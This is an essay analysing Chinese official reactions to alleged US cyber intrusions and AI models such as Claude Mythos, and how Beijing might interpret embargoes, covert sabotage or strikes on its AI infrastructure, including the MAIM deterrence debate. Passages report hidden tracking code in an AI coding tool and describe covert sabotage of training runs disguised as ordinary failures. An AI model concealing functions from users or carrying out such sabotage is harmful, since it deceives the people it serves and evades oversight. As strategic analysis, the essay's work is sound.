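Beijing responded mainly by pressuring Chinese buyers. In August officials discouraged companies from using the H20, especially for government work, and in September the regulator told the largest internet companies to stop buying another Nvidia chip made for China. It does not appear to have published any findings about the alleged backdoors.

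### The National Time Service Center

The National Time Service Center in Xi'an generates and distributes Beijing Time, China's official time. Telephone networks, banks, power grids and the armed forces need synchronized clocks, so a fault at the centre could spread widely. On 19 October 2025 the Ministry of State Security accused the US National Security Agency (NSA) of stealing information from the phones of the centre's staff in 2022 and then attacking the centre with 42 types of "special cyberattack weapons", according to an Associated Press report in Fortune (2025).

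The ministry claimed to have "irrefutable evidence", according to *China finds "irrefutable evidence" of US NSA cyberattacks on time Authority* (Paganini, 2025). The same day, China's computer emergency response centre published a technical report that attributed the cyberattacks to the NSA, partly because the tools resembled ones that had leaked from the agency years earlier. That is more evidence than the internet regulator gave against Nvidia, but other hackers can copy leaked tools, and outsiders cannot check the rest of the evidence.

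The ministry alleged theft and intrusion, but did not allege that anyone had changed the time. The damage it described was hypothetical and included failures in communications, finance and electricity. State media went further. The headline of Cui (2025) in China Daily, *Ministry exposes US plot to tamper with Beijing Time*, presented an intrusion that might have allowed tampering as a plan to tamper.

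The ministry also chose the timing of its accusation, which it published in the middle of a trade confrontation, ten days after Beijing had announced its broadest rare-earth controls. Some of the alleged events were three years old by then. The accusation evidently did not prevent a deal, since Xi and Trump agreed their truce in Busan eleven days later. Beijing announced no specific retaliation for the alleged events.

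Chinese diplomats have since used the case to rebut American accusations of hacking. On 26 August 2026 the US Justice Department said it had seized the domains of two hacking platforms, which it linked to Chinese state-sponsored hackers. The next day the Foreign Ministry's Lin Jian cited the Time Service Center case as proof that Washington was preparing for "large-scale sabotage in the future", according to Global Times' *US statement lacks factual evidence and turns facts on their head* (2026). No Chinese ministry has come closer, in these cases, to describing a planned American attack on the systems the whole country runs on. Lin then called for dialogue and complained that Washington had never answered the charge.

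### Accusations about AI in 2026

The most specific charge about China's AI companies came from a weaker source, an unnamed cybersecurity expert who spoke to Global Times. The expert said that NightEagle, a supposedly American group active since at least 2023, had targeted leading Chinese firms in chips, AI and large language models. *China rejects US cyber smear* (Feng, 2026) reports the expert's claims that the group began sustained attacks on industries that use large models once China's own models took off, and that in one case it stole an organisation's emails for nearly a year. The expert said the group mainly sought to steal intelligence. This is different from sabotage, though an intruder who can read a company's files may also be able to damage them.

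In July 2026 the National Vulnerability Database, a platform run by China's industry ministry, warned that Anthropic's programming tool Claude Code posed "a serious threat" because it could send sensitive information abroad without the user's consent. The evidence for this was good. *Anthropic hits back after China warns of Claude Code 'backdoor' risks* (Chow, 2026) reports that Anthropic had confirmed a week earlier that it had hidden code in the tool to track users' locations. The company wanted to stop people from copying its models by distillation, and it added that nobody in China was supposed to be using the tool.

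The platform advised developers to uninstall the affected versions or upgrade to a newer one. Even in this case, which had the best proof of a hidden function in an American AI product, Chinese officials left people free to keep using the product.

### Chinese reactions to Mythos

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos in April 2026 and gave it only to selected organisations, none of them Chinese, which could use its ability to find software flaws to repair their own systems. Within weeks, a representative of a Chinese think tank asked for access at an unofficial diplomatic meeting in Singapore with Anthropic staff, who refused. TelecomLive's *'Chinese request' to Anthropic for the AI model* summarises a New York Times report that American officials believed Beijing had almost certainly approved the request. In June, Washington cut off all foreign access.

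By August, Chinese officials regarded Mythos as a possible offensive cyber weapon and resented being unable to use it even for ordinary purposes, according to unnamed Bloomberg sources cited in The Next Web's *China champions open AI to the world*. The officials were drafting options, including sanctions and adding American AI firms to a restricted-entity list, in case Washington acted first against Chinese AI companies. These trade measures would not stop a cyberattack, and a listing would have very little effect on Anthropic, which does no business in China.

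#### The state security minister's six risks

Chen Yixin, the minister of state security, gave the fullest official statement in the internet regulator's magazine on 13 September. According to *China spy chief points at US AI models in cyber threat warning* (Martin, 2026), Chen named Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber as signs of a "disruptive upgrade" in hacking, but did not allege that anyone had used either against China.

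The Chinese text, which the financial site JRJ (2026) excerpted, sets out six risks:

| Risk from AI | What Chen wrote was in danger |
| --- | --- |
| Hostile forces spreading rumours and fakes | "Our political security, institutional security, and ideological security" |
| Automated hacking, with Mythos as an example | China's critical information infrastructure |
| Espionage and leaks | State data, trade secrets and personal information |
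| Technology controls and closed models | The balance of the global AI industry |
| Opaque or biased algorithms | Social governance and public order |
| Intelligentized warfare | The initiative on the battlefield |

Chen mentioned political security only in the first. There, Chen cited the more than 500 million people in China who use AI products as a reason to fear false information spreading among them, not to fear their losing AI. Wang (2026) argues in *The Missing Resistance in China's AI Debate* that ideological control and regime security are at the core of Beijing's idea of AI safety, and Chen's order of priorities fits that argument.

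Chen wrote of "our" political security and "our country's" infrastructure, but described technology controls impersonally, saying only that "certain countries" restrict technology for "relevant countries" and so unbalance the industry. A minister who believed that chip controls endangered the Party could have written "our" there too. Chen may have been careful because Xi was due in the United States eleven days later, though Chen still named two American models.

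Chen proposed the same remedies for attacks and embargoes. According to China Daily's *Minister calls for AI risk control system* (2026), they included stricter security reviews, a monitoring platform, new laws, and more research on chips and basic software.

#### Could China match it?

Some Chinese developers expected to catch up quickly. In June, Jie Tang, a co-founder of the AI company Z.ai, predicted on social media that China would have a model to match Mythos before the end of 2026, ChinaTalk reports. Meanwhile, security companies and state universities were building teams of AI agents and training specialists to counter AI-driven threats, according to ChinaTechNews' *Chinese Tech Giants and Academic Institutions Mobilize Against AI-Driven Cyber Threats* (2026).

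Pukar Hamal, who runs the American firm SecurityPal AI, doubted it, telling Axios that China lacked the most advanced chips and enough data (*China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate*, 2026). By June, Axios noted, OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber outperformed Mythos 5 on key benchmarks, so a Chinese company that matched the April version of Mythos would still be behind.

But China may not need to match the best American model to do damage with AI. In November the New York Times reported that hackers had entered a system used by at least three American intelligence agencies, and that investigators suspected them of using an AI tool built by a Chinese engineer (ynet's *Suspected Chinese Cyberattack on the CIA*, 2026). On 5 December, *Computer Systems of Several American Agencies Breached with AI Tools* (Marin, 2026) described similar suspicions about hackers linked to China. If these suspicions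 are right, Beijing can answer an American cyberattack in kind, which should make Mythos less frightening.

### Why hacking and chip controls look worse together

A rival that can both impose an embargo and launch cyberattacks could destroy equipment and then stop the victim from replacing it. An embargo alone works slowly and leaves existing chips running, and a victim can repair the sudden damage a cyberattack can do if replacements are for sale.

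Suppose, for illustration, that an attack permanently disabled a fifth of China's AI computing power. If replacing it took three months, the loss would equal about 18 days of the whole country's AI computing (0.2 × 0.25 × 365). If an embargo meant that replacement took three years, the loss from the same attack would be 219 days, twelve times as much.

Chip controls could also leave China more exposed to hacking. Defenders need computing power to build and run models that find software flaws before an enemy does, and the controls limit how much they have. American companies with access to Mythos could repair their software months before Chinese companies had anything similar. If a data centre failed for no obvious reason, officials who already believed that Washington wanted to hold back Chinese AI would be quicker to suspect an attack, even if the cause was a faulty cooling system.

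The fewer American chips and programs China uses, the less it has to fear from functions hidden inside them, so a complete embargo would gradually end the worry that led to the Nvidia summons. This helps explain why Chen could prescribe self-reliance for both problems, though it is not a full answer because Chinese software has flaws too.

Chinese officials have rarely made this combined argument in public. Chen listed hacking and technology controls as risks without connecting them. The H20 summons came closest, because the regulator feared that a country that decided which chips China could buy might also be able to turn them off.

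### How the language compares with trade disputes

Beijing describes hacking in more frightening terms than trade restrictions but makes fewer threats over it. Lin spoke of sabotage and then asked for talks, while the Commerce Ministry threatened countermeasures over the American chip rule of November 2026. No official statement on the H20, the Time Service Center or Claude Code included a comparable threat.

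This probably has more to do with the kind of dispute than with how serious Beijing thinks each one is. A trade ministry can demand that Washington withdraw a published rule, but it makes less sense to demand that the NSA end an operation it has never acknowledged, especially when China also spies on the United States. If Beijing did retaliate for an intrusion, it would probably do so in secret, so the public record would not show it.

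Officials also mix the vocabularies of trade and security. When the Justice Department alleged in August that hackers had broken into the Federal Reserve and NASA, China's embassy in Washington responded in the standard language of a trade complaint. It objected to "discriminatory restrictions" on Chinese companies and promised to protect their legitimate rights, the Chinese news site Huanqiu (2026) reported.

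Beijing responds more mildly to ordinary disputes over AI. In September the Foreign Ministry called American claims that Chinese laboratories had stolen from American models "groundless" (Deccan Chronicle's *China Says US Accusations of AI Theft Are 'Groundless'*, 2026). Days later Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, urged Washington to curb China's AI capabilities, and the ministry dismissed this as "fearmongering" (BNN Bloomberg's *China bristles at Anthropic CEO's 'fearmongering' about its AI development*, 2026). Beijing evidently treats a businessman who recommends such a policy differently from a government that carries it out.

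### Alarm, mobilisation or sales?

Beijing might publicise a foreign threat because it is frightened, because it wants citizens and officials to be vigilant, or because it wants them to buy Chinese products. All three motives would produce much the same announcement, so it is hard to infer the motive from the announcement alone. Wang's account of censorship is another reason for caution, since Chinese experts who comment on such cases work within limits the state sets.

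The commercial motive is easiest to see in the Nvidia case. Beijing raised the alarm just after Washington had allowed H20 sales to China again, in a market that Huawei wanted. The day after the summons, Chinese experts predicted a "huge blow" to Nvidia's global business if the risks proved real (CTILS's *China shows zero tolerance for chip backdoor risks in Nvidia probe*, 2025). With Mythos, Chinese security firms stood to gain. Ten days after Mythos launched, China Electronics News (2026), a trade newspaper, reported that people in the industry were calling it "cyber-nuclear-weapon-grade". The article also described it as an opportunity for domestic companies with their own security models.

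The Time Service Center case looks more like mobilisation. The ministry announced it on the social media platform WeChat, and the Chinese public can more easily understand a threat to Beijing Time than one involving an H20 chip. A security service that had just found a dangerous intruder would have reasons to keep quiet until it had closed every way in, so publicising the case years later suggests that the ministry thought the immediate danger had passed.

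The request in Singapore and the worries that officials reportedly voiced in August are better evidence of alarm because both came in private, where there was no public to mobilise and nothing to sell. But officials preparing for a summit may also have wanted their complaints to reach an American news agency.

Beijing's willingness to make sacrifices would distinguish the motives. If officials feared a remote shutdown, they would remove Nvidia chips from sensitive systems even where no Chinese chip could do the work, and would worry just as much about foreign equipment that China can't replace. If they mainly wanted to help Huawei, they would warn more loudly when it had chips to sell and less when it ran short. A mobilisation campaign would produce slogans and training for officials but few changes to equipment. The evidence so far counts against great alarm about the chips. In 2026, months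 after the regulator had warned of backdoors in the H20, universities that support China's armed forces were still trying to get Nvidia's more powerful H200.

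## Would a crippling effort be read as an attack on Party rule?

So far Beijing has faced export controls that its companies could partly work around and intrusions that it alleged but could not prove to outsiders. No government has tried to disable most of China's capacity to train or run advanced AI. Predictions of how the leadership would interpret such an attempt are therefore extrapolations, and they differ widely. Beijing might see an attack on the regime, hard economic competition, or grave harm to China's security and development that leaves Party rule intact.

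### The case for each answer

The argument that Beijing would see a mortal threat depends on what would follow the damage. If another state crippled Chinese AI and kept building its own, its lead would grow every year, and China might never catch up. Beijing would negotiate from weakness over everything from tariffs to Taiwan. The Party bases its claim to rule partly on having ended China's subordination to foreigners. Leaders who already believe Washington wants to contain them, and who list development among China's core interests, could conclude that the damage was meant to subordinate China permanently.

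Cai Cuihong, a professor at Fudan University in Shanghai, describes this fear from the Chinese side in *Beyond the "Thucydides Trap"?* (2025). Cai writes that China worries that American export controls and alliances will lock it permanently into a restricted niche, unable to break through in large models or chips. Cai also cites another scholar's view that both powers equate a technological lead with their right to survive.

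The Western writers who come closest to this reading think superintelligence, AI far better than humans at nearly all intellectual tasks, would let one country dominate the rest. Proponents of deterrence by sabotage predict in TIME's *The Nuclear-Level Risk of Superintelligent AI* that Xi would not "stand idly by" if an American monopoly on power were imminent. In *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, Delaney estimates about a 70 per cent chance that China would expect near-total disempowerment if the United States alone developed superintelligence.

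Delaney counts either the fall of the Communist Party or China's loss of great-power status as disempowerment. These outcomes are quite different. Britain stopped being a great power without changing its system of government, and a Chinese leader might find the loss of great-power status intolerable without expecting the Party to fall. These forecasts are also about what America might gain, and give little direct evidence of what China might lose. The gain and the loss are connected only if Beijing believes that someone else's AI will be decisive. Without that belief, losing advanced AI would be a severe setback but not disempowerment.

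One reason to think Beijing would read a crippling effort as economic competition is that it has answered four years of chip controls with mineral controls, complaints and summits. Lu Chuanying of Tongji University gives a deeper reason to expect this to continue. In *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S.* (Xiao, Sun and colleagues, 2026), a Tsinghua University collection, Lu writes that China's strategic documents don't explicitly use the concept of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can learn and reason across many fields. In Lu's account, Washington concentrates resources on breakthroughs in the most advanced models, while Beijing treats AI as infrastructure to spread through the economy.

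A government that thinks this way would lose less if its companies couldn't train the next frontier model than if all its computing power went, which would damage every industry that had come to depend on it. Lu's account therefore supports the economic reading well for a halt to frontier training, but less well for an attack on data centres in general.

The middle answer fits the Party's vocabulary best, since the white paper lists development and the political system as separate red lines. Cai's position also fits this answer, as Cai writes that building AI that China controls is a strategic requirement for national security and economic development, as well as an industrial policy. Yet Cai concludes that the two countries are in "symbiotic competition", because shared supply chains, shared dangers and international research communities limit how far either will take the competition.

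Cai's conclusion is hard to use for predicting the response to a crippling effort, because a total embargo would cut the supply chains that are supposed to restrain both sides, and probably many of the research ties too. Cai's theory explains why neither government has much reason to begin such an effort, but it gives less guidance on what Beijing would do if the other side began one anyway. The middle reading is also vague, since a "grave injury" could lead to anything from tariffs to war. Anyone who adopts it still has to explain how grave the injury would be.

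### Deterrence by sabotage

One influential theory depends on governments believing that AI puts their survival at stake. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), in *Superintelligence Strategy*, call it mutual assured AI malfunction, or MAIM, after nuclear mutual assured destruction. They argue that states would sabotage any rival project that seemed likely to produce superintelligence, and that the expectation of sabotage would deter states from starting one. Saboteurs would begin with espionage and covert interference, move to open cyberattacks, and bomb data centres only as a last resort.

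Delaney, who works at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, reduces the argument to three claims:

1. China will expect near-total disempowerment if the United States develops superintelligence and no other country has anything similar.
2. If so, China will sabotage American AI, delaying it by at least six months.
3. If both are true, the United States will back down rather than risk a world war.

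Delaney gives the first claim a probability of about 70 per cent and the other two about 60 per cent each, assuming the claims before them are true. The probability that all three are true is therefore 0.7 × 0.6 × 0.6, or about 25 per cent. It would be 15 per cent if each estimate were ten points lower, and 39 per cent if each were ten points higher. The estimates are one person's judgement, but they show that three claims can each seem likely when it is unlikely that all three are true.

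Delaney makes China the saboteur and notes that one could swap the roles, but the effect of sabotage depends on whether the weaker or the stronger power carries it out. Cai cites a Federal Reserve estimate that the United States has about 74 per cent of the world's high-end AI computing power and China about 14 per cent, a ratio of roughly 5 to 1. If China destroyed half of America's share, the ratio would fall to about 2.6 to 1, closer to balance. If America destroyed half of China's, it would rise to nearly 11 to 1, closer to the monopoly that MAIM's proponents say no state can tolerate.

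Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, defend sabotage as self-defence against a rival's bid for total dominance. An American effort to cripple Chinese AI would resemble MAIM, and Washington could credibly call it self-defence, only if Washington stopped its own most dangerous AI work at the same time. If it carried on, Beijing would have good grounds to assume the worst about American intentions. Delaney similarly warns that China would probably provoke escalation if it sabotaged American AI while racing ahead with its own.

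Delaney's third probability doesn't apply to China either. Delaney argues that Washington might back down because American voters care little about dominance and a lot about avoiding nuclear war. Chinese leaders don't face elections that they could lose, but if they backed down they would have to explain a humiliation to a public that the Party has taught to resent humiliation. However, China has fewer nuclear weapons than the United States, which gives its leaders a reason for caution. It is hard to say which consideration would matter more.

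#### The objections

Wildeford and Delaney, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won’t work*, compare MAIM with nuclear deterrence and find that it lacks most of the conditions for stability. A nuclear launch is unmistakable, whereas AI improves by small steps, and no single step obviously justifies an attack. A state can see missiles coming and knows who fired them, but it may misjudge a rival's AI or be unable to trace a cyberattack. Sabotage might also fail, since the victim can rebuild a data centre or move the work. Governments currently regard training AI as normal and bombing data centres as unacceptable, so a threat to bomb one may not be credible.

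Hendrycks and Khoja reply that MAIM relies on pre-emption and so doesn't need the conditions for reliable retaliation. The prospect of its project failing can deter a government even if it would never learn who was responsible. The red line they name is a large fleet of AI systems designing their successors without people, which they expect to take months or years to produce superintelligence. On norms, they point out that mutual assured destruction would have sounded absurd in 1930.

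This is a fairly good answer to the objection about deterrence, but it doesn't help much with the question of how Chinese leaders would interpret sabotage. A leader who discovers that someone has wrecked a training run will want to know who did it and what they plan to do next. If the culprit is unknown, the leader will guess based on existing suspicions.

Jason Ross Arnold warns in AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) that states may misjudge a rival's AI progress. Spies can count chips and data centres, but progress also comes from better algorithms, as DeepSeek's R1 showed. In Arnold's hypothetical example, American analysts see China stockpiling advanced chips and conclude that it is racing ahead. Their conclusion triggers sabotage, although Beijing was only preparing a national cloud computing service. China's plan to use AI throughout its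 economy makes this mistake more likely, because it gives Beijing an ordinary reason to build on a huge scale. Chinese leaders would know that the project was ordinary, so they would probably see the talk of superintelligence as a pretext.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argue in *Against racing to AGI* (2025) that better surveillance and security might make covert sabotage impossible. Deterrence would then depend entirely on threats to fire missiles, which they consider dangerously unstable. The Lowy Institute's *Nuclear fallacy* is more pessimistic, arguing that Washington and Beijing would each rather release an unsafe system than let the other finish first. In that case, the prospect of sabotage gives both a reason to hurry.

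Hendrycks and Khoja respond that many of these complaints are about the race for superintelligence itself and would apply without MAIM. They have a point, since a frightened government might attack a rival's data centres even if nobody had written a theory about it. *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* similarly notes that great powers afraid of subjugation have sometimes started preventive wars.

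### Does Beijing share the premise?

MAIM requires Chinese leaders to think about superintelligence roughly as the American proponents of MAIM do. Hendrycks and Khoja argue for presuming that analysts in China grasp the stakes as well as their American counterparts. That is a sensible default for a military planner, who loses more by underestimating a rival than by overestimating one, but they offer no Chinese evidence for it.

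Some evidence, including Lu's observation about official documents, points the other way. Delaney notes that influential people in China seem more sceptical than Americans that today's language models can become superintelligence. In *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) also judge that China does not yet appear determined to race to build it.

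But Chinese experts don't dismiss the subject. *AI Safety in China #24* describes a report by about 40 Chinese and international experts, co-led by Zeng Yi of the Chinese Academy of Sciences, for a conference run by China's internet regulator. They warned that AI threatened strategic stability "and even human survival", and that people might lose control of it as it approached superintelligence. Cai also counts superintelligence among the future dangers that all humanity would face.

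These warnings are about machines escaping everyone's control. MAIM also depends on Beijing believing that America could keep control of the machines and use them to dominate China. A government can fear losing control of the machines without fearing American domination, and it would then have a reason to seek common rules with Washington. If it did fear American domination, it would have a reason to race, steal or sabotage.

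Chinese officials and scholars do not seem to have answered MAIM by name. Cai's article, published months after the proposal, discusses mutual assured destruction, pre-emption and the difficulty of measuring a rival's AI, but doesn't mention MAIM. Lu doesn't mention it either, despite writing about how the two countries approach AGI. The closest thing to a Chinese answer is Xiao Qian's warning in the Tsinghua collection that governments may find it hard to tell a technical malfunction from a deliberate attack. Xiao recommends more communication about serious AI incidents, which would make little sense if one of the parties intended to cause them.

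The silence is weak evidence of indifference. Chinese censors restrict the debate about AI, and Yaqiu Wang reports that they have removed articles about whether China is becoming an "AI island" cut off from the world. Officials also have a diplomatic reason to stay quiet, because accepting that states may sabotage dangerous AI projects would help legitimise attacks on China's own.

### Three ways to cripple Chinese AI

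Whatever Beijing thinks about superintelligence, its interpretation of a crippling effort would depend a lot on what the other state did. The table compares a total embargo on computing power, covert sabotage of training, and a missile strike on a data centre in China.

| | Total embargo | Covert sabotage | Missile strike |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Intent | Declared, though Beijing may not believe it | Beijing has to guess | Hostile, whatever the explanation |
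| Method | Law, with allied help | Interference with data, software or equipment | Armed force on Chinese soil |
| Scale | Most of the sector, over years | Probably a few projects at a time | One site |
| Reversibility | Washington can lift it but can't give back lost time | Engineers can often restart from saved copies | Owners can replace machines, but not people |
| Visibility | Public from the start | Perhaps never discovered | Obvious within hours |
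| Timing: in a Taiwan crisis | Looks like preparation for war | Accidents start to look like attacks | Could start the war |

Comparing a move against Chinese AI with the same move against an unimportant target shows how much Beijing's interpretation depends on AI. An embargo on garden furniture would cause a minor trade dispute, and a foreign hacker who ruined a furniture company's computers would be a matter for the police. But a foreign missile that hit a furniture warehouse outside Chengdu would still cause a national crisis. Beijing's beliefs about AI therefore matter most in how it would interpret an embargo or sabotage.

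#### A total embargo

If Washington and its allies stopped selling China AI chips, memory, chipmaking machines and spare parts, and stopped renting it computing power abroad, China's existing chips would keep running. Beijing would therefore have months to argue, retaliate and find out what Washington wanted.

The harm to China would come from falling behind. Suppose, as an extreme case, that China's computing stock stayed constant while the rest of the world's doubled each year. China's share of the total would fall from 14 per cent to about 7.5 per cent after one year and 2 per cent after three. Huawei's production would slow the decline, perhaps by a lot, but at some point Chinese leaders would have to decide whether they could ever recover.

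Washington's stated purpose would matter more in this scenario than in the other two, because Beijing would have time to test it. If Washington asked for a verifiable limit on dangerous AI research in both countries, Beijing could negotiate over the terms and treat the embargo as brutal bargaining. If Washington made no demand that China could meet, or demanded changes to China's political system, Chinese officials would find it much easier to argue that the embargo targeted the Party, even if Washington denied this in the embargo's legal text.

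Beijing would most likely treat the embargo at first as serious harm to China's development and retaliate economically, and start to see it as an attack on Party rule only if retaliation and talks both failed.

#### Covert sabotage of training

A saboteur could corrupt training data, introduce small errors into calculations or make a cooling system fail. Such interference can be mistaken for the ordinary breakdowns that are frequent in large training runs. Meta reported in 2024 that one run on 16,384 chips had 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days, about one every three hours, mostly from faulty hardware.

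Investigators' conclusions would therefore depend heavily on what they already believed. Suppose their tests flag 90 per cent of real sabotage but also 10 per cent of accidents. If they start out thinking that one serious failure in a hundred is sabotage, a positive result raises the probability to only about 8 per cent, and they would replace a part. If a crisis has persuaded them that one in five is sabotage, the same result raises the probability to about 69 per cent, and they would probably alert the minister.

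If investigators did find foreign involvement, the way the saboteur got in might pose a greater danger to the Party than the loss of the model. Careful sabotage of a protected laboratory could well require an insider. Leaders who have spent years hunting for disloyalty in their own army would then have to ask who else was working for the enemy, which is a question of political security in the narrowest sense. Sabotage could therefore alarm the people who guard the regime even if it did little damage.

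Secrecy also makes it easier for leaders not to respond publicly. The Stuxnet worm, widely attributed to the United States and Israel, destroyed about a thousand centrifuges at Iran's Natanz enrichment plant around 2009 and 2010. Iran didn't go to war over it, though hackers linked to its government later disrupted the websites of American banks. Beijing could similarly keep the sabotage secret until it had closed the breach, then reply in kind.

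#### A missile strike

The UN Charter forbids states to use force against another state's territorial integrity and recognises a right of self-defence against armed attack, with no exception for data centres. Beijing could call a strike on one a violation of sovereignty without first settling any argument about AI, and every faction in the leadership could agree on that description.

A single strike would also be a poor way to cripple the industry, because it is the most provocative scenario but would do the least damage to AI. A data centre with the equivalent of 100,000 Nvidia H100 chips would account for less than 4 per cent of ChinaTalk's central estimate of China's computing power. Removing 80 per cent by force would mean destroying at least 23 such sites, if all the capacity were in China. That would be a war, and Chinese leaders would have to assume that a country willing to start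 such a bombing campaign might not stop at computers.

MAIM's proponents want governments to put data centres in remote places, where an attack would kill fewer people. In China this could make nuclear escalation more likely. Beijing is already steering data centres towards its inland west, and Gansu and Inner Mongolia contain both computing hubs and newly built fields of missile silos. Officers tracking a missile headed there might not know whether it was aimed at a data centre or a silo. Beijing's pledge never to use nuclear weapons first, which Qi Haotian presents in the Tsinghua collection as a source of stability, would then depend on those officers guessing the target correctly.

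Hendrycks and Khoja compare AI sabotage to American action against Iran's nuclear programme. The comparison is weak for this scenario because Iran had no nuclear weapons to retaliate with. Rendall and colleagues find it hard to imagine either China or the United States going to war to stop a nuclear-armed rival from doing something that looks harmless. They add that this might change if one side's AI were visibly and rapidly improving itself, and note that the United States risked nuclear war over missiles in Cuba.

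#### During a Taiwan crisis

The same acts would look more threatening if China and the United States were already close to fighting over Taiwan. An embargo could look like the start of a wartime blockade, and a data centre failure like the first strike on the PLA's command systems. Chinese commanders would have little time to investigate and would be under pressure to act before they lost anything else.

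Once a war had begun, however, the effect would shrink. Delaney points out that attacks on AI infrastructure would seem less outlandish after hostilities had broken out over Taiwan. Data centres would be another target alongside ports and airfields, and Chinese leaders would judge the threat to the Party by how the war was going. The risk of misreading a crippling effort is probably greatest in the weeks before fighting starts, when Chinese leaders could mistake it for the opening of a war that nobody had yet decided to fight.

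Rendall and colleagues also note that Taiwan produces a large share of the world's advanced chips, so an AI race would make a crisis there more dangerous. An embargo would add to the danger. As long as China benefits from Taiwanese chips, even indirectly, it has a commercial reason not to wreck the factories. If it had lost all access to the chips, destroying the factories would hurt its rivals far more than itself.

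### Seeing a threat and acting on it

Correctly predicting what Chinese leaders would think wouldn't be enough to predict what they would do. In 1969, after Chinese and Soviet troops fought on the border, Moscow hinted that it might attack China's nuclear installations. Chinese leaders feared a surprise attack enough to leave Beijing that October, but they also opened border talks with the Soviet Union that month. They had few missiles and a badly disrupted government, so greater fear of an attack gave them more reason to negotiate.

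This is a closer precedent than most because it involved a threat to destroy a strategic technology on Chinese soil. But Moscow never carried out the threat, so Beijing could back away from war without leaving an attack unanswered.

On 7 May 1999, American bombs hit China's embassy in Belgrade and killed three Chinese journalists. Many Chinese refused to believe Washington's explanation that it had used a bad map. Crowds attacked American diplomatic buildings, and Beijing suspended military contacts. Six months later, the two governments signed the agreement that cleared the way for China to join the World Trade Organization. China's leaders had decided that they needed growth more than revenge. They might decide differently today if bombs fell on Gansu, because the attack would be on China itself and its army is now far stronger.

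Chinese leaders can also exaggerate how essential AI is to the Party's survival. If Washington believed them, it might hesitate to interfere with China's AI. The claim would be easy to make after an attack and hard for outsiders to refute. But leaders who tell the public that the nation's survival is at stake will look weak if they then settle for a tariff concession. Delaney observes that China has issued many "final warnings" that came to little, so Washington might not believe a genuine one.

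Beijing's response would depend on whether its leaders thought they could win, what losses retaliation would bring, whether the damage was already done and whether the attacker was offering a way out. These considerations have little to do with how Beijing classified the injury. Leaders may negotiate over a mortal threat if they have no good military answer, and may go to war over a lesser injury if they think they can win or that their chances will only get worse.

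### Japan in 1941

People who warn about embargoes usually cite Japan's decision to attack the United States months after losing its American oil. Japan's leaders did not think the embargo would overthrow their system of government. On 5 November 1941 the prime minister, Tojo Hideki, told a conference held before the emperor that Japan would become a "third-class nation" within two or three years if it sat tight. If Tojo's fear of subordination was typical, a government can go to war over a grave injury to its rank and security, and proof that Beijing would not see a threat to Party rule would not guarantee peace.

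The embargo also became harsher than Roosevelt may have intended. Many historians think he meant the July 1941 freeze on Japanese assets to allow some oil sales, and that officials below him turned it into a complete stop. Tokyo could see only the result. Separate rules on chips, memory, machines and rented computing could likewise add up to a crippling embargo on AI that no one in Washington had decided to impose, though Chinese officials would struggle to believe it was unintended.

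The two cases differ in other respects. Chips, unlike oil, aren't used up, and Japan could replace its lost oil by seizing the wells of the Dutch East Indies, which produced more than Japan consumed. China can't solve a chip shortage by seizing Taiwan's factories, because they depend on Dutch machines, Japanese chemicals and American software, and would soon stop working without them. Seizing the factories could still deny their chips to others.

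Japan was also at war in China, and Washington wanted it to withdraw. Tojo and the army believed withdrawal would waste four years of sacrifice. An embargo on Chinese AI in peacetime would not force Beijing to abandon a war, although an embargo during an invasion of Taiwan would. Japan's leaders also hoped that early victories would persuade the Americans to accept a limited defeat. Nuclear weapons make such a gamble much less attractive to Beijing, even if they don't rule it out.

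The most important similarity is the sense of having limited time to act. Japan's navy could calculate roughly when its fuel would run out, and every month of talks left it with less fuel for fighting. Beijing would face no such deadline if it saw AI as a useful technology that other countries were improving faster. But if it came to believe that America was a year from superintelligence and had just disabled China's means of keeping up, it would have less time than Japan did.
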